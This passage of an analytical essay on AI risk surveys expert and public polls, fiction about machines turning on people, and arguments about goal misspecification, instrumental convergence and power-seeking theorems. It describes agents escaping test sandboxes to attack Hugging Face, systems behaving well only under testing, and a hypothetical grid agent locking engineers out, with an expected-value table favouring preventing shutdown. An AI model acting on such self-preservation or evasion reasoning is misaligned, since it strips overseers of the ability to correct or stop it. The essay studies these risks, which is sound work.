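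Narayanan and Kapoor don't hold the view that harmful AI needs a person behind it. They define misalignment as a case with no ill-intentioned user, and one form they discuss is an AI agent that "escapes" and copies itself. They think catastrophic misalignment may turn out to be impossible, but they don't say that anyone has shown this.

Zador and LeCun come closest to the second claim, though they alternate between it and the first. They call takeover "unlikely" and other risks "more concerning", which are comparisons, but end by promising that robots will stay under human command even in the worst case. Their list of real dangers also includes "failures in life-critical applications". A hospital's AI system could give a patient the wrong dose without anyone ordering or intending it. So they accept that AI can do harm without a person starting it, and rule out only an AI that decides for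 itself to seize power.

In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, Archer and Nobel Suhendra (2026) argue that it is contradictory to fear a system with general intelligence that ruins everything by following an instruction too literally. A truly general intelligence, they say, would notice that the instruction had become absurd and stop to clarify it. In their view, today's models can't do that, so what looks like rebellion is a limit of the machine's understanding.

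That may be a fair description of today's models, but it is not very reassuring, because a system could understand too little to question its orders and still be very good at hacking. A system that did understand what people meant might still ignore it. Archer and Suhendra also say that AI poses real risks, so the dispute is partly over the word "rogue". Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects to the same word, as an unhelpful way of making software sound human. Dropping the word does not explain why the agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack.

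### What AI experts believe

The people who build and study AI don't agree on this either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 of them. P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, and about 10% responded. Around two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

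Respondents rated nine statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Field groups three of them as "AI as a tool" beliefs, because people who agreed with one tended to agree with the others:

- Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives (37% agreed).
- Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated (43%).
- We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly (35%).

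The first statement is the survey's closest match to the claim that harmful AI needs a person behind it, and a little over a third of the experts accepted it. But 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Field describes two worldviews, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent, but the division is not that neat. Of the experts, 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought people generally overstate those risks, so at least roughly a fifth must have held both opinions, which are compatible.

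Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from AI safety, including scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than their supervisors. Among those who knew this idea well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. The difference was smaller for instrumental convergence, the argument that very different goals lead to the same sub-goals. Of those who knew that argument, 29% thought that future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the rest.

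Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. That is possible, since a person who has never thought about how to supervise a system cleverer than its supervisors may well be too confident that it could be switched off. But sceptics would also know less about the research if knowledge had no effect on anyone's opinion, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about AI safety. Their greater knowledge therefore doesn't settle whether they are right to worry.

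Counting who has heard of the arguments can't show whether they are right, so it is unsound to infer that either side is mistaken because it knows less. A sceptic could just as well say that fear of AI comes from not knowing how it works, since the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with some ordinary machine learning concepts.

How Field recruited respondents makes the problem worse. Most of the safety researchers came through the Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey, and people join such a programme because they think the risks are serious. They would both know the terms and reject the tool view. People interested in AI safety may also have been more willing to answer the email.

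The numbers are also small. About 25 people (23% of the sample) knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, and about four of them (15%) trusted the off switch.

The survey included a rough test of whether information changes minds. Each respondent read one of four short texts and then rated the statements again. Three of the texts warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI, included for comparison. Opinions barely changed. If ignorance were the main reason for scepticism, they might have changed more, although people can learn only a little from five minutes of reading.

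### When the instruction was innocent

The main objection to this view is that an AI system may do harm while carrying out an innocent instruction, as the cost-cutting grid agent did. An expert interviewed for PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* says that agents "go rogue" when they take actions their instructions didn't spell out, and that the harm grows as they get better at pursuing their objectives. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI wanted only a test result, but the agent broke out of its test environment while pursuing a benchmark, a standard test of ability, according to Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*.

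The usual reply is that such failures are engineering faults, which people can find and fix. Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, reports that LeCun blames the rogue agents on leaks in sandboxes, the sealed-off environments where developers test software. Narayanan and Kapoor had made the argument more generally a year earlier. They imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips from the store "as quickly as possible". If it took this literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its makers would shut it down and redesign it at once. Nobody would put such a machine in charge of anything important, because a system has to succeed at small tasks before people give it large ones.

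A cleverer system might behave well on the small tasks and badly later. Narayanan and Kapoor call this kind of deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. They point out that developers can examine a model's inner workings and use other AI systems to help detect the deception.

This reply is probably right for ordinary products, but it doesn't address who starts the harm. If a faulty sandbox let the agents out, the people responsible were careless, but they neither ordered nor intended the damage. Anyone who calls the failure an engineering fault therefore accepts that harm doesn't need a person who wants it, and is claiming only that competent people can prevent it.

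That claim can justify more caution as easily as less. The economist Daron Acemoglu, in Agenda Magasin's *Vi har bygget en motor* (2026), also thinks the problem may be simpler than AI taking control. He says people have built an impressive engine without making sure that the car can steer and brake, and concludes that we probably shouldn't drive it until it is roadworthy. LeCun, by contrast, opposes calls to slow down, and said in Seoul that developing AI is safer than building jets, as long as there are proper safety standards.

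The paperclip argument also assumes that faults show up while the stakes are low. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, which is supposed to catch such faults, but they did damage outside the company testing them. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they had paid too little attention to testing. They still find some comfort in the episode, because the agents were bad at covering their tracks and the public found out while such agents were far from able to do serious harm.

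AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that control without alignment is enough, and rejects giving "speculative" risks a lower priority. Aviation became safe partly because investigators could study each crash and improve the next plane. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to keep failing in ways that leave people time to learn from the failures. Their critics doubt that control will keep up with more capable systems. If the critics are right, the first very serious failure could be one that nobody can fix.

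## The view that a machine could choose to turn on people

A third of adults in the Quinnipiac poll worried more about autonomous AI agents than about people using AI. Some may have been thinking of the kind of blackout in which the agent wants people to suffer. In the popular version of this fear, a machine becomes aware of itself, starts to resent or fear its makers, and attacks them.

Writers told stories about machines turning on people long before anyone built an electronic computer, but in many of the best-known ones, people do something to the machine first.

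### Who starts it in the stories

Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein* (1818) already has much of the plot of later stories about machines that turn on people, though its creature isn't a machine. Victor Frankenstein, a student, brings a body to life and is so disgusted by it that he runs away. The creature learns to speak by secretly watching a family, and when it tries to befriend them, the son beats it. It later kills Frankenstein's young brother. When it meets its maker again, it tells him, "I was benevolent and good; misery made me a fiend."

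The Czech writer Karel Capek's 1920 play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* introduced the word "robot", from a Czech word for forced labour. His Robots are workers made of artificial flesh, and governments also use them as soldiers. They revolt and kill everyone except Alquist, a builder they spare because he works with his hands.

As the Robots surround the factory, its managers argue about who is to blame. One blames only the Robots. Alquist blames everyone who made them, whether for profit or for progress. The scientist Dr Gall confesses that he secretly changed the "irritability" of a few hundred Robots. Helena, the general manager's wife, says he did it because she asked him to, hoping that Robots who were a little more human couldn't hate people. Busman, who looks after the money, replies that Gall changed only one Robot in a million, so it made no difference. He blames the number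 of Robots, which was decided by customers' demand.

Gall admits he had to reckon with something like this, but neither he nor anyone else in the room ordered a revolt or wanted one. Although he was reckless, no human started the massacre.

The table compares these two works with five films.

| Work | What people do first | The first attack | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Frankenstein* (1818) | The maker abandons his creature, and others beat it | The creature kills the maker's young brother | Misery and revenge |
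| *R.U.R.* (1920) | Companies exploit the Robots, governments arm them, and a scientist makes some more irritable | The Robots revolt | Hatred and a sense of superiority |
| *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) | Officials give the ship's computer, HAL, a secret to keep from the crew, who later plan to disconnect it | HAL kills an astronaut | Protecting the mission |
| *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) | Leaders give a computer control of nuclear weapons, then cut its link to a Soviet computer | Both computers launch missiles | Ending war by ruling the world |
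| *The Terminator* (1984) | The military puts the computer system Skynet in charge of defence | Skynet starts a nuclear war | Seeing all people as a threat |
| *The Matrix* (1999) | Unclear, though at some point people block out the sun | Unclear | Survival |
| *M3GAN* (2022) | An engineer tells a robot doll to protect her niece from harm | The doll kills a neighbour's dog, then people | Protecting the girl |

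Some of these first moves are much more hostile than others. Frankenstein's neglect of his creature and the plan to disconnect HAL would give a person a grievance. Putting Skynet in charge of defence is foolish but not hostile, and the engineer in *M3GAN* means well.

The order of events isn't always clear. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, HAL wrongly reports a fault before the astronauts decide to disconnect it, so one could say that the computer went wrong first. The film leaves HAL's motives ambiguous. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name, HAL's job is to report information accurately, but it has orders to hide the mission's true purpose, and killing the crew would end the need to lie to them.

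In *The Matrix*, the rebel leader says that nobody knows who struck first. Later instalments of *The Matrix* and *The Terminator* put more blame on people. *Terminator 2* (1991) adds that Skynet's operators panicked and tried to shut it down, and an animated prequel to *The Matrix* shows people bombing the machines' city.

These seven works are famous but aren't a fair sample, and in other stories the machine has no excuse for turning on people. *Why Do We Fear The Robopocalypse?* (Korać, 2024) analyses nine films about dangerous robots and computers. In the earliest, *The Invisible Boy* (1957), a scientist lets a supercomputer teach his ten-year-old son because he believes it can't act independently. It hypnotises the boy and uses him in a plan to control the planet from orbit. In *Westworld* (1973), the androids in an amusement park start to break down and kill the guests. *Ex Machina*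 (2015) is closer to the pattern in the table, because the robot Ava is a prisoner whose maker intends to shut her down.

Even when people in these stories provoke a machine by mistreating it or trying to switch it off, nobody orders or intends the attack. Someone who fears a machine revolt can therefore accept that people would probably provoke it and still believe that the machine would decide to attack.

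The motives in the table also only partly fit the popular picture. Frankenstein's creature and Capek's Robots hate people, but HAL, Colossus and M3GAN are doing jobs people gave them, in ways nobody wanted. Korać finds that the machines in all nine films are morally indifferent to people and pursue their goals without regard to good or evil. He concludes that the films express a fear of becoming mere objects to a more powerful mind. His interpretation of the films doesn't establish whether audiences come away with that fear.

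### The best case for taking it seriously

The strongest argument for this view rests on real AI systems rather than on any of these plots. These systems already make plans and carry out long tasks alone, and they have deceived people in tests. No one ordered the break-in at Hugging Face, and the coin experiment shows that training can produce an aim that no one chose.

Suppose an AI agent runs a power grid and has learned to put keeping it running above almost everything else. The agent predicts that the engineers are about to switch it off, which would interrupt its work. It compares several plans and picks the one that scores best, which is to lock the engineers out of the control room. This agent has chosen to act against people in the same everyday sense that a chess program chooses a move. Its plan works only if it defeats the engineers, whereas the blackout caused by the cost-cutting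 agent described earlier was a side effect.

Developers might not discover such a tendency in time. If a system can recognise a test and behave well during it, its results will look the same as those of a harmless system.

It is even harder to know whether the system feels anything when it chooses. Researchers have no agreed test for sentience in machines. A language model has learned from many descriptions of human feelings, so it can produce convincing descriptions whether or not it feels anything. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports that most experts think sentient AI is possible, although experts don't think it exists yet. Nobody can rule out that a later system will have motives of its own, perhaps with feelings behind them.

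I find nothing wrong with this as an argument that the thing is possible.

However, the possibility that a machine could become hostile does not make it likely, since nobody can rule out that a machine will grow fond of people either. A claim that hostility is likely needs a reason why a machine's motives would bring it into conflict with people. The power grid example provides one, because the agent's goal conflicts with what the engineers want to happen next, but it requires no self-awareness or resentment. The popular picture adds both, and the evidence for them is much weaker.

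### What prominent people have claimed

Several eminent scientists have expressed similar views, though most accepted only part of this one. In a 1951 talk, the computing pioneer Alan Turing said that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that the first "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good clearly saw that it might not be docile, but he didn't predict an attack.

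Korać recounts that the physicist Stephen Hawking feared that fully autonomous robots could keep improving themselves until people could no longer compete, because humans evolve so slowly. Such robots could outclass people without disliking them. In 2015 Hawking said that the real risk with AI was competence, not malice.

Aleksandra Przegalinska, a philosopher of AI, came closer to the popular picture. In Korać's summary, she warned that robots could acquire some sense of subjectivity, pursue goals they chose themselves and reshape the world to suit them, as people have done. This scenario still doesn't require robots to hate people, since people have reshaped the world without hating most of the animals they displaced.

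Other well-known claims are about consciousness and don't mention an attack. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) quotes a February 2022 tweet by Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist at OpenAI, saying that today's large neural networks may be "slightly conscious". A few months later, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine argued that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient and needed legal protection. He was concerned for the chatbot's welfare, and he lost his job over the claim.

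Sutskever's tweet about machine awareness is not evidence that machines will take control, and Turing's prediction that they will doesn't depend on whether they feel anything. So the two statements together don't show that awareness would lead machines to take over.

### Two ways of seeing a mind

Psychologists use the term "mind perception" for the extent to which people see something as able to think, plan and feel. The term describes the observer's perception, so a person can perceive a mind in a machine that has none, or fail to perceive one that is there.

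*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) describes the survey by Gray and colleagues that made the theory popular. People looked at pictures and short descriptions of 13 entities, including a baby, a robot and God, and rated their mental abilities. The ratings varied along two main dimensions. Gray and colleagues called one of them agency, which covers making plans and carrying them out, and the other experience, which covers having sensations and emotions. People rated the robot's agency between a young chimpanzee's and a five-year-old child's, but its experience about the same as a dead person's.

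Other psychologists have proposed anywhere from one to five dimensions. The distinction between agency and experience is still useful here because a resentful machine would need agency to attack and experience to resent anything.

Ladak and colleagues asked 975 Americans to each rate 13 of 26 entities, including actual AI systems, animals and objects. Participants rated each entity's agency, meaning its ability to make plans, work towards goals and exercise self-control, and its experience, meaning its capacity for physical or emotional pain and pleasure. Cicero, which Meta built to play the strategy game Diplomacy, had the highest agency score of any AI system, about the same as a chicken's. People rated ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. A robot dog had the highest experience score of any AI, but it was still well below an ant's.

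This evidence suggests that people saw AI as having a modest ability to plan and almost no feelings, which isn't much like Capek's Robots. But they were rating the systems of the time and could easily expect later ones to be different.

### How many people think AI can feel

Results from the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey are more mixed. Anthis and colleagues surveyed nationally representative samples of American adults, 1,232 in late 2021 and 1,169 in spring 2023. They also asked another 1,099 people a different set of questions in 2023. They defined sentience as the capacity for positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering.

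In the main 2023 survey, 18.8% of respondents thought that some existing AI was sentient, 42.2% thought none was, and 39.0% weren't sure. Asked whether AI could ever be sentient, 38.2% said yes and 23.8% said no. The median guess was that sentient AI would arrive in five years.

Far more people felt threatened by AI than thought it was sentient. In 2023, 74.7% agreed that AI may be harmful to future generations, up from 69.2% in 2021. The share who thought it may harm people in the United States rose from 64.5% to 70.4%, and the share who thought it may harm them personally rose from 50.7% to 58.7%. Belief that AI was already sentient didn't change significantly over the same period, so it can't easily explain the increase in fear.

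The fear could still be of machines that people expect to become sentient soon. Respondents in 2023 expected sentient AI sooner than those in 2021, although the researchers had changed the wording of that question and advise caution. "Harmful" could also mean anything from lost jobs to a massacre.

In the extra 2023 survey, people rated large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average ratings were 57.7 for thinking analytically, 44.1 for seeking power, 42.8 for having their own motivations and 32.7 for experiencing emotions, so people apparently found it easier to imagine a chatbot seeking power than having feelings.

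In that survey, 47.9% agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and 57.2% agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems. These figures add up to more than 100%, so some people probably agreed with both. As with the other extinction polls, the 47.9% figure doesn't measure how many Americans expect machines to rebel.

A ban on developing sentient AI also had strong support, at 69.5%. But 62.9% supported a ban on general AI smarter than humans, which need not be sentient, so sentience isn't the only thing people object to.

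### Which is more frightening, acting alone or feeling?

Surveys can't easily show whether people fear a machine because it might feel or because it might act alone. Stories and news reports tend to combine the two, so Pauketat and colleagues ran experiments to separate them. They define autonomy as the capacity to self-govern, which means more than working without approval of each step.

Three pilot studies, with 374 Americans in total, preceded the main experiments. In one, 124 people explained autonomy and sentience in their own words. They associated autonomy with independence, freedom, decision-making and control, and sentience with feeling, thinking, awareness and consciousness. In another, 100 people ranked the abilities that belong to each. They put emotions, pleasure and pain under sentience, but also free will and human-like intelligence. The last pilot, with 150 people, tested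 the descriptions for the main experiments.

The four main experiments had 2,702 participants. Each person read about Corion, an imaginary "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations and looks up information. In the first experiment, half read that Corion could switch itself on and set its own goals. When a breeze cooled the room, for instance, it turned itself on and decided to read about wind and heat instead of doing its calculations. The other half read that Corion stayed off until somebody turned it on. In the second experiment, Corion either felt intense pleasure at the breeze or felt nothing.

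The third and fourth experiments described Corion as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. The fourth left out the words "autonomy" and "sentience", in case people's existing ideas about them were affecting the results.

After reading about Corion, participants rated how harmful they thought robots and AI in general might be, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect of autonomy on perceived threat | Effect of sentience on perceived threat |
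|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | d = 0.28 | Not tested |
| 2 | 256 | Not tested | d = 0.32 |
| 3 | 741 | Partial eta squared = .01 | No significant effect |
| 4 | 1,451 | Partial eta squared = .003 | No significant effect |

Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within the groups. A d of 0.28 is small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who read about the autonomous Corion would feel more threatened about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the description had no effect.

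Partial eta squared is roughly the share of the variation in people's answers that one factor explains, after setting aside what the other factor explains. Autonomy explained about 1% of the variation in the third experiment and 0.3% in the fourth. These effects convert to d values of about 0.24 and 0.11. The effect in the fourth experiment was barely statistically significant (p = .043), even with more than 1,400 people.

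In the separate experiments, sentience had a slightly larger effect than autonomy. When the descriptions covered both, only autonomy made Corion seem more threatening. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that people who read only that Corion had feelings assumed it could also act alone. The second experiment provides good evidence for this, because readers saw the sentient Corion as far more autonomous than the unfeeling one (d = 1.64), although the text described only its feelings. Readers had less to guess when the text said whether Corion was autonomous. Another possible reason the researchers mention is that news about AI had changed by the third experiment, after the release of ChatGPT.

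A machine with both autonomy and feelings wasn't reliably the most frightening. In the third experiment, people who read about a Corion with both felt more threatened than those who read about one with neither, or with feelings alone, but not significantly more than those who read about one with autonomy alone. In the fourth, no two individual groups differed significantly.

Sentience mattered much more for other reactions. It explained 61% of the variation in how much mind people saw in Corion in the third experiment and 49% in the fourth, compared with 14% and 11% for autonomy. It also made people somewhat more willing to treat AI as deserving moral concern. An analysis of all the experiments together found that sentience had the larger average effect (d = 0.90, against 0.70 for autonomy), but that average covers all the reactions, so it doesn't show which trait had the larger effect on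 perceived threat.

Autonomy didn't increase support for banning advanced AI in any of the experiments. Sentience increased support in the second experiment, reduced it in the third and made no difference in the fourth, so these results look more like noise than a real effect.

The effects on threat may be small partly because Corion is a harmless assistant that skips its maths to read about the wind. A single story about one machine also can't be expected to change many people's opinion of AI in general. Every participant also read that Corion's boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues stopped. In fiction, this sort of treatment starts revolts, so the results might be different for a machine that wasn't mistreated.

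### Does a machine have to wake up first?

An autonomous machine with no feelings made people slightly more uneasy in the experiments. This suggests that their fear doesn't depend entirely on a machine "waking up", although many people talk as if that would have to happen before it could be dangerous.

Some of the disagreement may be about words. Participants in the pilot study included free will in their idea of sentience, so a person who worries about AI "becoming conscious" may mainly fear that it will stop doing what it is told. Explaining to that person that computers can't feel would then not address the worry.

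The experiments measured only people's reactions, so they don't show what would make a machine dangerous. But the power grid example suggests that a machine wouldn't have to be sentient to be dangerous. To keep the engineers out, the agent needs to predict what they will do, find a plan that stops them and have access to the locks. It could do all this without being afraid of being switched off. Sentience could still matter if feelings gave a machine a new reason to attack.

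This also means that evidence against machine sentience is less comforting than it sounds. Proof that no computer could ever feel anything would rule out a machine that turns on people because of its feelings, as Frankenstein's creature does, but not one like HAL, which could turn on them without feeling anything.

### Are we giving machines human motives?

The most common objection to this view is that it projects human motives onto machines. People do this readily. Anthis and colleagues mention a 1944 experiment by the psychologists Heider and Simmel, in which people attributed human characteristics to simple geometric shapes moving around a screen. A chatbot that writes fluently about itself encourages such attributions far more than a moving shape does.

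The stories also support the objection. Frankenstein's creature behaves like an abandoned child, and Čapek's Robots behave like exploited workers. Their revenge makes sense to us because we know what people do in such situations. Zador and LeCun's argument about our primate ancestors is a version of this objection.

The objection is convincing against the idea that any clever machine would naturally resent its makers. It is less convincing as a general rule, because language models learn from human writing, which is full of people who lie, hold grudges and take revenge. A model trained to continue such writing might pick up some of the behaviour that goes with those motives, even though it has no ancestors that fought for dominance. Testing is needed to find out how much of this carries over into what an AI agent does, because the fact that machines aren't people doesn't settle the question.

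The usual reply is that a machine's behaviour can be hostile in effect whatever causes it. In Capek's play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, according to Seton Hill University's guide, a Robot will occasionally throw down its work and gnash its teeth. The managers think it has a defect, while Helena thinks it is developing a soul. In either case, the Robot could be dangerous to a person standing next to it.

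This reply is correct, but it gives up part of the original view. If the motive doesn't matter, neither does whether the machine resents us, and the remaining claim is that a system could act against people for reasons nobody intended. This claim is less dramatic than the popular picture and easier to defend.

The machine's motive does matter when people decide how to respond. Frankenstein's creature promises to leave people alone if its maker builds it a companion, and a machine with a real grievance might also respond to better treatment. But better treatment would not stop an agent that locks engineers out because doing so scored best. The engineers would have to change its goal or make sure it never controlled the locks.

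## The view that AI could do great harm without anyone intending it

The grid agent locks out its engineers because they are about to interrupt its work toward its goal. It doesn't hate them, and nobody ordered it to keep them out. Many AI safety researchers think that a huge range of goals, including dull ones, could lead to the same conflict, and that a capable enough system could do catastrophic harm as a result.

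People who hold this view argue that training can leave a system with aims its makers didn't intend. Whatever a system's aims, it will usually achieve them better if it stays switched on and has plenty of resources. People may want to switch it off or use those resources themselves, so a system that tries to stay on and keep its resources can end up working against them.

### How a system gets the wrong aim

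Developers can't write down everything they care about, so in training they reward something simpler that usually goes along with it. This can go wrong when a system finds a way to earn the reward without doing what the developers wanted. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes a simulated gardener whose designers rewarded it for leaving as few visibly dry tomatoes as possible. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. In another experiment, researchers wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it according to how high the top of the red brick was when the system let go. The system stood the red brick on end and let it fall.

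Researchers call this goal misspecification. Even a well-chosen reward can fail through goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a different aim that happened to earn the same reward during training, as the agent in the coin game did. Thorstad describes a similar game in which an agent learned to open chests with keys but also came to treat collecting keys as a goal. When there were lots of keys, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests.

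These mistakes are harmless, but later ones may not be. Researchers still find it hard to read a model's aims from its inner workings, and a system with an aim people would object to has a reason to hide it. Making systems more capable won't necessarily help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to discover unwanted behaviour that the feedback mistakenly rewards.

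Thorstad doubts that mistakes of this kind will grow into catastrophes. Many of the examples involve very simple systems, and any current language model can explain why hoarding keys would be silly. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everybody tumours so it can test more drugs. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was far from the best available. It rejected the plan and replied that its goal would be to save lives and end suffering.

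That answer is good evidence that the model can recognise what is wrong with the plan, but weaker evidence of what an agent would do after long training that rewarded results, because knowing the right answer doesn't guarantee acting on it. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that current training can lead agents to "knowingly violate safety instructions". If so, a better grasp of instructions won't be enough to prevent harm. Still, breaking out of a test environment is far less serious than giving everyone tumours, and Thorstad is right that somebody has to explain how one would lead to the other.

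### Why very different aims lead to the same sub-goals

The usual explanation is instrumental convergence. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that self-preservation may be a basic drive of advanced AI systems, even if nobody programs it in. The best-known version of the idea is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's, from 2012. He wrote that some things would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them.

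In Russell's example, a robot that fetches coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off even if it doesn't fear death, because it can't fetch the coffee once it's off. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists other sub-goals that writers have proposed, including getting resources and information, thinking better and keeping one's options open. Another is keeping one's goals unchanged. For example, a system that makes as many paperclips as possible has a reason to prevent anyone from altering it to make as few as possible, because the change would lead to fewer paperclips.

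This is compatible with Zador and LeCun's argument that intelligence brings no drive to dominate. The coffee robot has no such drive. It stays on because it has to be on to fetch the coffee, and it would do so even if natural selection had never produced an aggressive animal.

The argument also relies on what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that we can infer little about a system's final goals from its intelligence. Someone who thinks any sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is right and want to do it will reject this thesis and have much less reason to fear AI.

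### A calculation with an off switch

A small example shows how the sub-goal of staying on could arise. Suppose an agent scores 1 if it finishes its task and 0 if it doesn't, and there is a 5% chance that someone will switch it off first. It can rule this out, perhaps by locking the control room, but the time and effort would lower its score by 0.01.

A system that maximises expected value multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Leaving the switch alone has an expected value of 0.95. Locking the door to prevent the shutdown has an expected value of 1 minus 0.01, or 0.99, so the system locks it.

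This calculation has no term for anger, resentment or a wish to live, or for why people might want to switch the system off. If they had noticed that it was poisoning the city's water, the comparison would still be 0.99 against 0.95, unless the system's goal took harm to the city into account.

Suppose that training has also made the system averse to interfering with its off switch, and that this aversion subtracts a penalty from the value of preventing a shutdown. If the penalty is more than 0.04, preventing the shutdown is worth less than 0.95, and the system leaves the switch alone. Other changes can also reverse the choice.

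| Situation | Value of leaving the switch alone | Value of preventing shutdown | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.95 | 0.99 | Prevent |
| A penalty of 0.05 for interfering | 0.95 | 0.94 | Leave alone |
| Only a 0.5% chance of shutdown | 0.995 | 0.99 | Leave alone |
| Interference works one time in ten | 0.95 | 0.945 | Leave alone |
| The task is worth 100, with the same penalty of 0.05 | 95 | 99.94 | Prevent |

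A system too weak to stop people from interfering has no reason to try, because an attempt that would probably fail isn't worth making. Its good behaviour is therefore poor evidence of how a strong system with the same goals would behave.

The last row of the table may be the most worrying, because a penalty big enough for a small task can be far too small for a large one. With a task worth 100, the penalty would have to exceed 4.99. Developers could try to make the penalty grow with the task, or make it so large that no task could outweigh it. But developers don't set a penalty directly in a language model. They can only reward the model for accepting shutdown in the situations they think of, and hope that it learns the general rule.

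They would also have to decide what counts as interfering. A system that never touches the locks might still talk the engineers out of switching it off, or finish the dangerous part of its work before they arrive.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

One invented task can't show that most goals lead to this behaviour. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to prove a more general result.

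The analysis uses a standard model called a Markov decision process. The world has a finite number of states, and the agent's actions move it from one to another. Each state gives a reward, and later rewards count for somewhat less than earlier ones. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy collects more total reward. An agent's power in a state is, roughly, how much reward it could collect from there, averaged over many different ways of assigning the rewards.

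Nobody knows what rewards a future system would pursue, so Turner and colleagues consider many possibilities. They take an assignment of rewards to states, swap the rewards between states, and count the versions in which each action is best. If going right opens up the same pattern of possible futures as going left, plus some extra ones, then going right is best in at least as many versions as going left.

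Such models usually represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave. For example, an agent might be able to either shut down or enter a room with three states, and stay in any of the three for as long as it likes. If four different rewards are assigned to the four states at random, shutdown will have the highest reward a quarter of the time. A patient agent does best by reaching the state with the highest reward, so the other three quarters of the time it does better by staying on. If the room had 99 states, staying on would be better 99 times out of 100.

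The mathematics is sound, but it depends on strong assumptions. The agent must follow an optimal policy, be able to observe the whole state of its world, and have goals that take the form of rewards that add up over time. Each way of swapping the rewards must also count equally, as though a system's goals were picked at random.

Later work relaxed some of these assumptions. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli point out that the real world isn't fully observable and that trained agents needn't be near optimal. They found similar tendencies in a much wider class of decision-makers. Krakovna and Kramar argued in 2023 that an agent whose learned goal fits its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

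None of these results predicts what a particular system will do. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which uses them in its own argument, stresses that "tend to" describes a pattern across many possible goals, not a fact about any one agent. It also notes that Turner, who led the original work, has since argued that trained systems don't aim at reward.

### Where critics attack the argument

Thorstad's main criticism is that instrumental convergence treats several different claims as one. Power might help an agent reach its goals, but the agent might not seek it, or might seek some power without seeking so much that humanity permanently loses control of its future. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't necessarily rob a bank, even with no chance of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law also matter to Thorstad. In the off-switch example, these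 scruples are a large penalty. To predict a catastrophe, one has to show that AI systems would have weak scruples or none.

Thorstad also objects to predicting a system's behaviour by counting states, and imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of states in which the agent does nothing except count sheep and from which it can never return. Because Dreamland offers more possible futures than either room, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that most goals favour going there. If real systems behaved like this, engineers could make them safe by offering them Dreamland. If a clever system would instead realise that counting sheep in a thousand ways is much like being off, the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do.

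Thorstad has more sympathy for the second answer, which seems more plausible. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the theorems to forecast how real systems will behave. It weakens the off-switch calculation less, since that calculation doesn't count states. An agent that has to finish a task would find Dreamland as useless as shutdown, so it would have the same reason to avoid both.

Another objection is that an AI system's goals aren't drawn at random. Developers choose its training examples and rewards with some care, so we learn little about the goal it will get by counting all the terrible ones it might have had. Similarly, Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at minus 100. Someone could have those two values swapped, but Thorstad didn't avoid becoming that person by chance.

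Tarsney defends part of the argument in response to work by Thorstad and others. Tarsney drops the assumption that rewards add up over time and assumes only that an agent maximises the expected value of some set of preferences, which Tarsney admits is still a substantial assumption. On each of four definitions of power, an agent with randomly chosen preferences is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the less powerful one.

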